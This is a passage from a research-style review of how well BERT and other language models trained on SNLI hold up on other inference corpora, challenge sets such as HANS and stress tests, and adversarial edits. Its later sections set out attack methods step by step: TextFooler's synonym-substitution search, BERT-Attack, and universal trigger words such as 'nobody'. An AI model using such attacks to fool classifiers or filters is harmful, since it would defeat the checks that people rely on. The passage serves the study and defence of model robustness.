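SICK's creators simplified the captions and removed names, modal verbs such as "might" and most references to time. They then used rules to generate new sentences, for example by adding a negation or switching between active and passive voice. Crowd workers judged the resulting pairs but did not write them.

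SICK's sentences therefore look odd next to SNLI's. One premise is "A person, who is riding a bike, is wearing gear which is black", and the entailed hypothesis replaces the person riding a bike with a biker. Another premise, "There is no man wearing a black helmet and pushing a bicycle", is contradicted by "One man is wearing a black helmet and pushing a bicycle". SNLI's premises are photo captions, which rarely mention what is absent, so an SNLI-trained model has presumably seen very few negated premises.

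The corpora also differ in their mix of labels. Each label accounts for about a third of SNLI, but about 56.5 percent of SICK is neutral, according to the label counts in a later revision of the corpus. Always answering neutral on SICK would therefore score about as well as BERT-base did. The similar score doesn't mean that BERT-base always answered neutral. It was trained on balanced labels, so it could not have learned that more than half of the SICK pairs would be neutral.

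The most important difference between SNLI and SICK is what counts as a contradiction. SNLI's workers knew that both sentences had to describe the same photo. SICK's workers got a short example of each label, but weren't told where the sentences came from or whether to assume the two sentences referred to the same people. If one sentence describes a little boy on a climbing wall and the other describes a little boy on the ground, they could be about two different boys, and many SICK workers labeled such pairs neutral. In SNLI, both sentences would be about the same boy, so the pair would be a contradiction.

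Talman and Chatzikyriakidis listed five randomly selected SICK pairs that SNLI-trained BERT-base got wrong, but one of the model's answers is correct under SNLI's convention. In the premise, a young child runs over fallen leaves, and in the hypothesis, a young child lies on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. SICK's label is neutral, and BERT-base answered contradiction.

Changing SICK's labels wouldn't remove all of the errors. BERT-base predicted neutral for "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard", and for a pair in which a woman takes off a cloak in one sentence and puts it on in the other. It predicted contradiction for a pair in which a man is knocked off a horse in one sentence and someone falls off a horse in the other. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.

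### How much of the loss comes from the labels?

If one sentence contradicts another, the second should also contradict the first. In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva (2017) found 611 SICK pairs, about 6 percent of the corpus, where the workers' labels broke this rule. Most of these pairs were labeled a contradiction in one direction and neutral in the other. Some involved plain mistakes or ungrammatical sentences. Kalouli et al. attribute 520 of the 611 pairs to the corpus's design, mainly to the use of "a" and "an" without guidance on whether the two sentences shared a subject.

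Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, then revised the labels of the whole corpus. They ran five logic-based programs on it and kept an original label if enough of the programs produced the same one. A neutral label had to match all five. The researchers labeled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand, giving each pair one label for strict logic and another for common sense, since people often disagree about which standard to apply. For example, cutting a tomato doesn't strictly entail slicing it, but most people would accept the inference.

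Under strict logic, 1,176 of the 9,927 pairs (11.8 percent) got a different label or were found to be ungrammatical or absurd. The paper's text gives a figure of around 9 percent, but its table adds up to 1,176. Under common sense, the total was 1,099 (11.1 percent).

Errors in SICK's labels can explain only part of the gap between BERT-base's scores on SICK and SNLI. If its answers had differed from the original label and matched the new one on all 1,176 corrected pairs, its SICK score would rise from 56.9 to about 68.7 percent, still almost 22 points below its SNLI score. The real gain would very likely be smaller. The most common correction, from neutral to contradiction, affected 699 pairs and would add about seven points if BERT-base had answered contradiction for all of them.

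However, the ceiling doesn't account for a difference in how the revised corpus and SNLI label unrelated sentences. If a man is walking in one sentence and a dog is eating in the other, Kalouli and colleagues label the pair neutral, and they note that SNLI would treat it as a contradiction. Their revision left 4,801 neutral labels in place under strict logic, and it isn't clear how many of those pairs an SNLI worker would label as contradictions. For every 1,000 such pairs that BERT-base also labelled as contradictions, the difference in convention would account for about ten points of the loss. Measuring this properly would require relabelling SICK under SNLI's instructions and running an SNLI-trained model on the relabelled pairs, which the 2023 paper did not do.

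It did train BERT-base on SICK and test it elsewhere, again with three labels. After only 4,500 training pairs, the model scored 85.3 percent on SICK's original test labels. BERT-base can evidently do well on SICK's sentences once it has seen how SICK's workers used the labels. Some of the 85.3 percent comes from copying those workers' inconsistencies, since the same model scored 80.6 percent when the test labels followed strict logic.

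On SNLI, the SICK-trained model scored 44.8 percent. The small training set is not the main reason, because Jiang and colleagues' BERT-base reached 78.1 percent on SNLI's development set after training on about 5,500 SNLI pairs. Training on the corrected SICK labels didn't help. The model scored 43.4 percent with the strict-logic labels and 43.9 percent with the common-sense labels. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that the model may do poorly on captions without a verb, such as "boy in field", because SICK has only complete sentences. Another plausible reason is the treatment of unrelated pairs, which their corrections did not resolve.

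An older result also suggests that a model can learn something useful about sentences from SNLI and still get SICK's labels wrong. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues found that a simple neural network trained on SNLI did badly when they tested it directly on SICK. But when they trained it further on SICK, it did much better than a network trained on SICK alone. The further training evidently taught it how to apply SICK's labels.

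The 33.5-point loss on SICK is evidence that a model with an SNLI score near 91 percent can be wrong on more than 40 percent of another corpus's pairs, even when those pairs also come from captions and have the same three label names. It is much weaker evidence that BERT-base cannot infer, partly because SICK may test a slightly different definition of inference, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledged.

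The loss on MultiNLI is harder to attribute to differences in labeling, because its workers followed nearly the same instructions as SNLI's. The 8.5 points lost by training on SNLI instead of MultiNLI are therefore a better indication of what BERT-base failed to learn from SNLI, although they include any gain it would have made by learning MultiNLI's own artifacts.

### What a test on one new corpus can establish

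A test on a new corpus can precisely measure one trained model's accuracy on that corpus. With nearly 10,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.4 points for BERT-base's MultiNLI score and 0.5 for its SICK score. These standard errors don't indicate how far the model's accuracy on a third corpus might be from these two scores, which are 18.6 points apart.

Reducing that uncertainty would require testing on more corpora, not on more pairs from the same one. Preferably, each corpus would differ from SNLI in only one respect. SICK differs in several, so one can't work out from a single score how many points the model loses to each difference.

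Doing well on one unfamiliar test also doesn't make a model robust in general. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis included KIM partly because it had held up better than its competitors on a challenge set that changed single words. Its knowledge of word relations helped there, but it still lost 26.9 points on MultiNLI and 32.8 on SICK. Similarly, BERT-base was far ahead of the older models on MultiNLI, which gave no reason to expect that it would do no better than ESIM + ELMo on SICK.

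## Evidence from challenge sets built around one weakness

BERT-base's scores vary even more between challenge sets than between corpora. After training on SNLI, it scored 91.1 percent on a set of one-word substitutions, about the same as on SNLI, but only 37.8 percent on a set of pairs about quantities, where random guessing would score 33 percent.

### Breaking NLI: one changed word

In 2018 Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg built Breaking NLI, a set of 8,193 pairs, by taking premises from SNLI's training set and replacing a single word or phrase in each to make the hypothesis. A synonym or a broader term gives entailment, an antonym or an incompatible term gives contradiction, and a narrower term gives neutral. In the premise "A man is playing a guitar", replacing "guitar" with "instrument" would give entailment, "piano" contradiction and "electric guitar" neutral.

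Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, list these scores for models trained on SNLI:

| Model, trained on SNLI with three labels | SNLI test | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI GPT | 89.9 | 83.8 |
| BERT-base | 90.5 | 91.1 |

ESIM and KIM are less than a point apart on SNLI but almost 18 points apart on Breaking NLI. BERT-base leads OpenAI GPT, another pre-trained transformer from 2018, by 0.6 points on SNLI and by 7.3 on Breaking NLI. Of these four models, the one with the highest SNLI score also has the highest score on Breaking NLI, but the small gaps on SNLI don't indicate how large the gaps on Breaking NLI are.

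BERT doesn't seem to need training on SNLI in particular for this. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI, and it scored 92.2 percent on the same set. They think the large and varied pre-training text is the most likely reason BERT beats KIM, which has WordNet's word relations built in. GPT's score of 83.8 percent suggests that pre-training is not always enough.

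BERT-base's 91.1 percent accuracy is only 3.7 points above the 87.4 percent it would score by always answering contradiction, because the set has 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and just 47 neutral pairs. It got 96 percent of the entailments and 91 percent of the contradictions right, but only 11 percent of the neutral pairs, or about 5 of the 47. Those 47 pairs are too few to conclude much about how it handles narrower terms. The premises also appeared in its training data, though with different hypotheses.

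Each hypothesis differs from its premise by only one word or phrase, so a model that judged by word overlap alone would label nearly every contradiction as entailment. The precision and recall that Li and Sethy report imply that BERT-base made this error on only about 4 or 5 percent of the contradictions.

### HANS: the same words in a different arrangement

In HANS there is no changed word to notice, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

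In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base five times on SNLI, using three labels. The five models averaged 90.9 percent on SNLI's development set and 58.9 percent on HANS, which has two labels. Always answering entailment would score 50 percent on HANS.

BERT-base fine-tuned on SNLI scored 58.9 percent on HANS. This score is not reported by label, but the two halves of HANS are equally large, so it is the average of the scores on the halves. If the model got the entire entailment half right, it got 17.8 percent of the non-entailment half right. BERT-base trained on MultiNLI instead got 97.7 percent of the entailment half right and 32.4 percent of the other. If the SNLI-trained model did equally well on the entailment half, it got about 20 percent on the non-entailment half, far below chance.

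The more detailed results are all for models trained on MultiNLI. Chien and Kalita tested BERT-base on each of the three rules that HANS targets. Each rule is a special case of the one above it:

| Answer entailment if the hypothesis... | Example where this is wrong | Entailment half | Non-entailment half |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The managers were advised by the athlete" / "The managers advised the athlete" | 97.2 | 54.7 |
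| is an unbroken string of words from the premise (subsequence) | "The managers next to the professors performed" / "The professors performed" | 99.5 | 9.5 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the boys slept, they would not eat" / "The boys slept" | 99.0 | 22.9 (calculated) |

The calculated figure differs from the 4.88 percent in the paper's summary table. That entry can't be right, because the five constructions in this part average 22.9 percent in the detailed results, while the summary figures for the other two parts match their averages. The 4.88 is probably a copying error, since it also appears in the same table as ESIM's subsequence score. With the correction, BERT-base averages 29.0 percent over the non-entailment half, close to Delbari and Pilehvar's 32.4.

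Accuracy varied widely between the constructions behind these averages. BERT-base got about 77 percent right when the hypothesis was the clause after "if" or "unless". For example, "Unless the professor danced, the student waited" doesn't entail that the professor danced. But it got 0 percent right when the hypothesis was the main clause. It labeled "The lawyers shouted" as entailed by "Unless the bankers called the professor, the lawyers shouted". It also scored close to 0 on sentences with "or", treating either half of "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" as entailed by the whole sentence.

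A score on one construction may not hold for another copy of the model. McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base correctly labeled none of the pairs with swapped subject and object, while Chien and Kalita's correctly labeled 72.9 percent, although both had the usual accuracy on MultiNLI. The low average on the non-entailment half is a more reliable finding because it appears in both the 2019 and 2025 results.

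In the same experiment, BERT-large, which has 24 layers instead of 12, averaged about 53 percent on the non-entailment half, much better than BERT-base. Its MultiNLI score was only slightly higher (85.8 versus 84.2). Chien and Kalita conclude that the additional layers help with syntax. That is plausible, but they don't report repeated training runs, and HANS scores vary a lot between runs.

HANS and Breaking NLI both have high word overlap, but BERT-base mostly detects when one word has changed and mostly fails when the words are the same but their grammar changes the meaning. Overlap alone therefore can't explain its failures. Pre-trained BERT has some grammatical knowledge, since it does well on tests of subject-verb agreement. Chien and Kalita suspect that it doesn't learn to use this knowledge for inference because MultiNLI pairs rarely require it. SNLI pairs may require it even less,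 since a model can label many of them correctly from word counts alone.

### Six stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from actual errors. They took 100 pairs that a strong 2017 model had got wrong on MultiNLI and sorted them by apparent cause. Word overlap accounted for 29 percent of the errors, negation for 13 percent, antonyms for 5 percent and numbers for 4 percent, while 26 percent had no obvious cause. They then generated larger sets automatically for six of the causes, all using the three NLI labels:

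- **Antonyms:** They replaced a noun or adjective in a MultiNLI sentence with its opposite and paired the new sentence with the original. "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story", and the label is always contradiction.
- **Numbers:** They took premises from algebra problems and changed the quantities. "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails that he has less than 750 pounds. Swapping the two sentences gives a neutral pair.
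- **Word overlap:** They added "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set.
- **Negation:** They did the same with "and false is not true".
- **Length mismatch:** They added "and true is true" to the end of each premise five times.
- **Spelling:** They misspelled one word of the hypothesis, for example "teh" for "the".

The added clauses are always true, so a premise or hypothesis with one attached is logically equivalent to the original, and the label can't change.

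Five of the tests use MultiNLI sentences. An SNLI-trained model already does worse on those than on SNLI, so the right baseline for these tests is its score on unaltered MultiNLI, not its 91 percent on SNLI. The table uses the 75.5 percent that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured, which comes from a different training run than the stress-test scores.

| Test, three labels | BERT-base trained on SNLI | BERT-base trained on MultiNLI | Best of six older models, trained on MultiNLI |
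|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered MultiNLI pairs | 75.5 | 84.3 | 74.2 |
| Length mismatch | 70.6 | 82.3 | 63.7 |
| Word overlap | 59.2 | 59.0 | 58.3 |
| Negation | 51.4 | 56.0 | 52.4 |
| Numbers | 37.8 | 42.6 | 31.3 |

The stress-test scores for BERT-base come from Delbari and Pilehvar, and those for the older models, on the matched sets, come from Naik and colleagues. Trained on MultiNLI, BERT-base beats the best older model by 10 points on unaltered pairs and by almost 19 when the premise is padded. Its lead is less than a point on the word overlap test, which adds four meaningless words to the end of the hypothesis, so its general superiority did not predict its performance on that test.

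Delbari and Pilehvar left out the antonym test, because all its pairs have the same label, and give no spelling results. For BERT-base trained on MultiNLI, Chien and Kalita report only an average of 74.3 percent across all the tests except the one on numbers. The three scores in the table for word overlap, negation and length mismatch average 65.8 percent, so if the two models were similar, BERT-base must have scored above 74.3 percent on antonyms and spelling together. The older models did worst on antonyms, scoring between 4 and 36 percent.

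The word overlap and negation tests differ only in the clause added to the hypothesis, so comparing them shows how much the negation matters. The SNLI-trained model lost about 16 points when the clause was "and true is true" and about 24 when it was "and false is not true". So only about 8 of the 24 points are due to the words "false" and "not", which a model that had learned SNLI's artifacts would probably associate with contradiction. For the MultiNLI-trained model, negation accounts for only 3 of the 28 points lost.

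Most of the loss on the negation test must therefore come from having an irrelevant clause at all. Strange wording alone doesn't explain this, because the SNLI-trained model lost only about 5 points when the same clause was repeated five times in the premise. It may matter that the clause is in the hypothesis, because a hypothesis that adds something the premise doesn't mention resembles SNLI's neutral hypotheses, which contain invented details. Counting how often the model switched to neutral would be a good way to check this.

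The negation test also can't show whether a model understands "not", since a model can ignore the added clause and still answer correctly. Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, instead built pairs in which the negation affects the answer. They pointed out that negation is underrepresented in the standard inference corpora and that a model can often ignore the few cases there are. Transformers trained on those corpora had trouble with the new pairs.

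On the numbers test, BERT-base barely beats random guessing with either training corpus. Results for the SNLI-trained model also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The premises come from algebra problems, which don't resemble photo captions, so unfamiliar text could be part of the reason. The arithmetic is too easy to be a reason. When Naik and colleagues had people check 100 of the pairs, at least two of the three checkers considered 98 percent of them trivial for humans.

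The three models that Delbari and Pilehvar trained finished in the same order on SNLI, on each of these tests and on HANS. RoBERTa-base always came first and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, always came last. But the differences in SNLI accuracy did not predict the size of the gaps on the other tests. RoBERTa-base was 0.9 points ahead of BERT-base on SNLI, 12 points ahead on negation and only 0.3 points ahead on numbers.

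### Adversarial NLI and later models

Nie and colleagues introduced Adversarial NLI in 2020. People wrote its hypotheses to try to make a trained model give the wrong label, and they could use whatever worked, so the collection isn't limited to one weakness. It has three rounds and three labels.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models, none of them BERT, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. The models included RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5. For each challenge set, the researchers reported the best score by any model with at least 85 percent in-distribution accuracy. On the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, these scores were 66.0, 53.5 and 49.6 percent.

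The best model's in-distribution accuracy was 92.1 percent, which matches that of the SNLI-trained T5-11B, a model about 100 times the size of BERT-base. Its SNLI score was therefore only one or two points above BERT-base's usual 91 percent. It still got about half of the third-round pairs wrong, and BERT-base would presumably do no better on them.

| Challenge set | Best score of the 19 models | Gap to that model's in-distribution accuracy |
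|---|---|---|
| Breaking NLI | 97.9 | 6.7 higher |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5 | 6.6 lower |
| Counterfactually revised SNLI | 82.9 | 9.2 lower |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | 6.8 higher |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 lower |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 lower |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 lower |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 lower |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 lower |

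BERT scored 80.5 percent on SNLI-hard, a set of hard SNLI test pairs. People edited the revised SNLI pairs to change their labels.

The table leaves out the total for HANS because the figure Gupta and colleagues give, 98.9 percent, is very likely the lexical overlap score entered twice. The score and the gap are both identical to those for lexical overlap. The three parts of HANS are equally large, so no model's total can be higher than the average of the best scores on the parts, which is 80.1 percent. The HANS totals for two other models in the paper do equal the averages of their parts.

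Even so, the largest models nearly solved the lexical overlap part, while the best scores on subsequences and constituents were only about 20 points above the score from always answering entailment. On the stress tests, the best score was about 77 percent when "and false is not true" was added, compared with about 90 percent when words were misspelled. Scores therefore vary from set to set for larger models as well as for BERT-base.

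Gupta and colleagues also collected 101 pairs of training and test sets that researchers had used to measure robustness, drawn from 177 papers from 2020 to 2022. For 14 of these pairs, at least one of the 19 models scored over 90 percent in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the paired test set. They argue that these 14 pairs are no longer useful for studying robustness.

This requirement is weak because one good model out of 19 is enough to meet it. Most of the 14 involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, and several others use only one category of a challenge set. The only qualifying transfer between two complete inference corpora was from MultiNLI to SNLI, where T5-11B fell from 91.5 to 90.2 percent.

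The reverse transfer, from SNLI to MultiNLI, just missed the limit, with a loss of 3.3 points. After training on SNLI, T5-3B, a smaller version of the same model, scored 92.2 percent on SNLI and 88.9 on MultiNLI, while BERT-base scored 90.4 and 75.5. The two models were less than 2 points apart on SNLI but more than 13 apart on MultiNLI. Again, transfer to one new corpus didn't guarantee transfer to another. On Dialogue NLI, which uses sentences from conversations, the smallest loss by any SNLI-trained model was 30.9 points, from 91.2 to 60.4 percent.

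Several of the standard challenge sets remained difficult for models newer than BERT. All 19 models date from 2022 or earlier, so these results don't show what current systems can do.

### Is the fault in the model or in its training?

Delbari and Pilehvar argue that a low challenge-set score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the relevant knowledge. They distinguish BERT's layers, which produce a vector *C* for each sentence pair, from the output layer, which turns *C* into a label. The vectors for entailed and non-entailed HANS pairs might be separable even if the output layer labels nearly all of the pairs as entailment.

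To test this, they froze the SNLI-trained model and trained a new linear classifier on the vectors of labelled HANS pairs. It scored 93.9 percent, compared with 56.3 when they shuffled the labels. On the numbers test, a new classifier scored 96.3 percent, compared with 37.8 for the original output layer. In a similar comparison of two MultiNLI-trained models, one scored 67.6 percent on HANS and the other 52.8, but a new classifier could separate the vectors about equally well for both models.

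This is good evidence that the vectors contain the information needed to label these sets correctly. It is less clear that this information amounts to knowledge of inference, because both sets come from rules or templates that leave recognizable patterns. Naik and colleagues made each neutral number pair by swapping the sentences of an entailed one, so "more than" or "less than" usually ends up in the premise, and a new classifier could learn to recognize neutral pairs from that. In HANS, "or" in the premise may likewise be enough to recognize one of the constructions. Training the new classifier on some HANS constructions and testing it on others would give more convincing evidence.

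Delbari and Pilehvar have a reply to the suspicion that their method always succeeds. They applied it to a paraphrase-recognition model and tested on PAWS, a set of difficult sentence pairs with high word overlap. A new classifier scored only 61.4 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for shuffled labels. But PAWS may have fewer traces of this kind, so the contrast fits both explanations.

They also trained BERT-base on data in which word overlap did not predict the label. High overlap makes entailment more likely in MultiNLI, so they selected 235,000 training pairs in which the three labels were equally common at every level of overlap. The model's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose from 32.4 to 48.8 percent, but its accuracy on the entailment half fell from 97.7 to 79.1 percent, so overall accuracy barely changed (from 65.0 to 63.9 percent). They take this as evidence that the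 overlap rule was not the main cause of the failure. Another reading is that the model lost much of its preference for entailment but became no better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart. If so, the link between overlap and entailment in the training data did cause the preference, but removing that link was not enough to teach the model the grammar.

Chien and Kalita describe another method, from Liu and colleagues (2019), for telling whether a failure comes from the model or its training data. Researchers train the model on a small part of the challenge set and test it again. If it now passes and keeps its accuracy on the original test, the original training data lacked something the model needed. If it still fails, the more likely cause is the model's design or the way it learns. If it passes but does worse on the original test, the challenge set probably has some peculiarity, such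 as too many pairs with one label. Even a model that passes may have learned only the templates it was trained on, because models that learn one template often fail on the next.

Different training data can improve results on challenge sets even when it includes no challenge pairs. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, an inference corpus that crowd workers and a language model produced together. The model scored 78.3 percent on WANLI's own test set but 92.0 percent on HANS, at least 12 points more than any of the models trained on the older corpora. It also did slightly better than those models on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI. In-distribution accuracy did not predict these results because the corpora differ so much in difficulty.

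### Does a set built on failures exaggerate fragility?

One can object that researchers publish challenge sets because models fail them, so a collection of such sets will make any model look fragile.

The objection is right that these errors are rare on ordinary test data. The model whose errors Naik and colleagues sorted got 25.8 percent of the matched MultiNLI pairs wrong. Numbers caused about 4 percent of those errors, which is roughly 1 percent of all pairs, even though the model scored only 21.2 percent on the numbers test. Antonyms caused errors on about 1.3 percent of all pairs, and the model scored 15.1 percent on the antonym test. These estimates depend on only 100 sorted errors, but they show that a model can score very low on a challenge test for a weakness that causes few errors on ordinary data.

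Some failures also come from questionable labels in the tests. When Naik and colleagues checked the generated labels, at least two of three people agreed that the label was contradiction for 86 percent of the antonym pairs. For the padded premises, people gave the expected label 85 percent of the time. A model could get a perfect score on these tests only by repeating some labels that people don't accept. That is a reason to ignore small losses, but it can't explain a score of 38 or 51 percent.

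How much the selection matters depends on which model's failures the makers used. It matters most for Adversarial NLI, where a writer's hypothesis was usable only if a model got it wrong. A model used in the collection would score far below its general ability, and similar models would probably score too low as well. The stress tests came from the errors of a 2017 model with a different design, so BERT-base had a fair chance at them. It did well on the padded premises and on Breaking NLI, where ESIM had done badly, so building a set around one model's weakness evidently doesn't guarantee that the next model will fail it.

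The objection that BERT fails because the sentences are odd is weakest for HANS. Both halves use the same kind of artificial sentences about doctors, actors and lawyers, so odd sentences should hurt BERT-base on both. But after training on MultiNLI, it got about 98 percent of one half right and about 30 percent of the other.

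## Evidence from altering SNLI sentences

Replacing one or two words in each hypothesis can lower BERT's accuracy on SNLI pairs from 89.4 to 4.0 percent. This drop is weaker evidence against BERT's robustness than it appears, because a program chose the words by trying many on the model until one changed its answer. Some replacements also changed the correct label.

Other studies changed the label on purpose, to see whether the model would change its answer too.

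### Searching for a word that changes the answer

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced a program called TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It sees only the probabilities that a model gives to each label, not the model's weights. To attack an SNLI pair, it leaves the premise alone and edits the hypothesis:

1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's output changes. The words with the most influence go to the front of a queue. It skips function words such as "the" and "when".
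2. For the first word in the queue, it looks up the 50 closest words in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms near each other. It keeps those that are close enough and have the same part of speech.
3. It tries each candidate in the sentence. A separate model, a sentence encoder, compares the new sentence with the old one, and the program drops candidates that change the sentence too much.
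4. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise it makes the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

In one pair, for example, "The child is at the beach" became "The youngster is at the shore", and BERT changed its answer.

The program attacked an uncased BERT-base model trained on SNLI with three labels, which scored 90.7 percent on the full test set. On 1,000 randomly chosen test pairs, the attack reduced the model's accuracy from 89.4 percent to 4.0 percent. The program changed 18.5 percent of the words, or about one and a half words in an average eight-word hypothesis.

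Two older models did about as badly as BERT on the altered pairs. InferSent's accuracy fell from 84.3 to 3.5 percent and ESIM's from 86.5 to 5.1 percent. BERT was three to five points more accurate than these models on the original pairs, but it had no such lead on the altered ones.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used a second copy of BERT to suggest the replacements in *BERT-ATTACK*. A list of synonyms is the same for every sentence, whereas BERT suggests words that fit the context. They attacked BERT on the same 1,000 SNLI pairs and compared the result with TextFooler and with an earlier search method by Alzantot and colleagues (2018):

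| Attack on SNLI-trained BERT, three labels | Sentence edited | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues' method | Hypothesis | 14.7 | 20.8% | 613 |
| BERT-Attack | Hypothesis | 7.4 | 12.4% | 16 |
| TextFooler | Hypothesis | 4.0 | 18.5% | 60 |
| BERT-Attack | Premise | 16.1 | 9.3% | 30 |
| TextFooler | Premise | 20.8 | 33.4% | 142 |

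BERT's accuracy was 89.4 percent before each attack. Afterwards it ranged from 4.0 to 20.8 percent across different attacks and choices of which sentence to edit, so accuracy after an attack depends on the attack as well as the model.

### A worst case, not an average

An ordinary test counts a pair as correct if the model gets its one fixed wording right. After an attack, a pair counts as correct only if the model survives every wording that the program tries. Suppose each pair *x* has a set of edited versions *E*(*x*). Two different accuracies are then possible:

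- Average accuracy = the mean over *x* of the share of versions in *E*(*x*) that the model labels correctly.
- Worst-case accuracy = the share of *x* for which the model labels every version in *E*(*x*) correctly.

A model's accuracy after an attack can be far lower than its accuracy on the edited pairs. Suppose a model labels 89.4 percent of the original pairs correctly and, for those pairs, has a 5 percent chance of mislabeling each edited version, with independent errors. If a program tries 60 versions of a pair, the chance that the model labels them all correctly is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. Its accuracy after the attack would be about 4.1 percent, even though it would label 95 percent of the edited versions correctly.

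This is close to BERT's 4.0 percent only by coincidence. Errors on versions of the same sentence are not independent, TextFooler uses some of its 60 queries to rank words, and its search is guided rather than random. But the example shows that a model can score near zero without making frequent errors.

Another of Jin and colleagues' results gives a better idea of how often BERT fails on edited sentences. When TextFooler chose at random which words to replace, and replaced the same share of words as before, BERT scored 59.2 percent, a drop of about 30 points. The program still searched for the most damaging synonym of each word, so random synonyms would presumably lower the score less.

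In another test, BERT correctly labelled 67.7 percent of the edited sentences that InferSent had mislabelled and 59.3 percent of those that ESIM had mislabelled. Another model had already failed on every one of these sentences, so they are not typical either.

The 4.0 percent is therefore a reasonable forecast of BERT's accuracy against an opponent with unlimited access to the model, but a poor one for captions that people have reworded without trying to fool the model.

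### Do the edits keep the correct label?

Replacing a word with a near-synonym is more likely to change the correct label in inference than in most tasks. A positive film review stays positive if one noun becomes slightly more specific. But Jin and colleagues point out that "a kid in a red hat is running" entails "a kid is running" and is neutral toward "a girl is running". If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence, a model that switches to neutral is right, but the attack counts it as fooled.

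The similarity check in step 3 does little to prevent this on SNLI. Without it, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 3.6 percent instead of 4.0, and the average similarity score hardly changed. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the sentence encoder being less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. BERT-Attack has the further problem that BERT often suggests antonyms, because words like "hot" and "cold" fit the same contexts. Li and colleagues filtered antonyms out only for sentiment tasks.

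Estimates of how often the label changes vary widely:

- On 100 SNLI pairs that TextFooler had edited to fool BERT, the labels people gave to the original and edited versions agreed 85 percent of the time. Some of the remaining 15 percent is probably ordinary disagreement, since individual SNLI workers matched the gold label only 89 percent of the time.
- On MultiNLI, the majority vote of three people matched the intended label for 90 percent of original pairs but only 70 percent of the pairs that BERT-Attack had edited. With 100 pairs of each kind, chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap.
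- Gupta and colleagues ran five attacks on their 19 models, trained on MultiNLI, and had GPT-4 label a sample of the edited pairs. For three of the attacks, apparently including TextFooler, the correct label had changed in about 40 percent of cases.

The last figure is probably a little too high, because Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 mislabels 10 to 20 percent of pairs, and many of these mistakes would make an unchanged label look changed. If GPT-4 were equally likely to miss a real change and to report a false one, the true rate would be about 33 to 38 percent.

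We can use these estimates to roughly correct the TextFooler result. The attack changed BERT's prediction from correct to incorrect on 85.4 percent of the 1,000 SNLI pairs. If 15 to 40 percent of those edits changed the true label, about 51 to 73 percent of all pairs had an edit that kept the label and caused BERT to misclassify the pair. The true share could be higher, because an attack that avoided invalid edits might have found valid ones for the same pairs. So BERT is still fragile under attack, though less so than its 4.0 percent accuracy under attack suggests.

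Gupta and colleagues go further and argue that the success of these attacks is exaggerated. The usual success rate is the share of correctly labelled examples for which the attack changes the model's answer. They count an attack as successful only if the edit also leaves the correct label unchanged and evades a detector, a separate BERT-base classifier trained to recognize edited text. Under this definition, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, falls from 94.9 to 6 percent.

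Much of that fall comes from the detector, which was trained on TextFooler's own edits. It wrongly flags only about 7 percent of genuine MultiNLI pairs, so it would be practical in a deployed system. But the classifier behind it still gets the edited pairs wrong. The relevant finding for judging whether BERT infers is therefore how often the label changed, not how often the detector caught the edit.

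### One word that works on almost every pair

TextFooler searches for a new edit for every pair. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead searched for single words that mislead a model when placed in front of any hypothesis. They still picked the words that misled the model most, but they then added the same word to every hypothesis in the test set.

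They attacked ESIM and two versions of another pre-BERT model, decomposable attention, all trained on SNLI with three labels. Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis lowered ESIM's accuracy from 89.5 to 0.03 percent on entailed pairs and from 84.6 to 0.5 percent on neutral pairs. For contradictions, the most damaging words, such as "joyously", lowered the three models' accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average.

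These words are mostly annotation artifacts. "Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the hypotheses. Wallace and colleagues could take words straight from the PMI ranking instead of searching for them. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to entailed hypotheses cut the decomposable attention model's accuracy on them to less than 4 percent. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the method in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* and reported similar results.

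Verma and Agarwal (2024) tested a newer model in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*. They trained ELECTRA-small, whose design is similar to BERT's, on SNLI with three labels. They found trigger words by attacking ESIM and added them to a sample of SNLI's development pairs. As a control, they added random words from SNLI's vocabulary:

| Correct label | No added word | Random word | Trigger word |
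|---|---|---|---|
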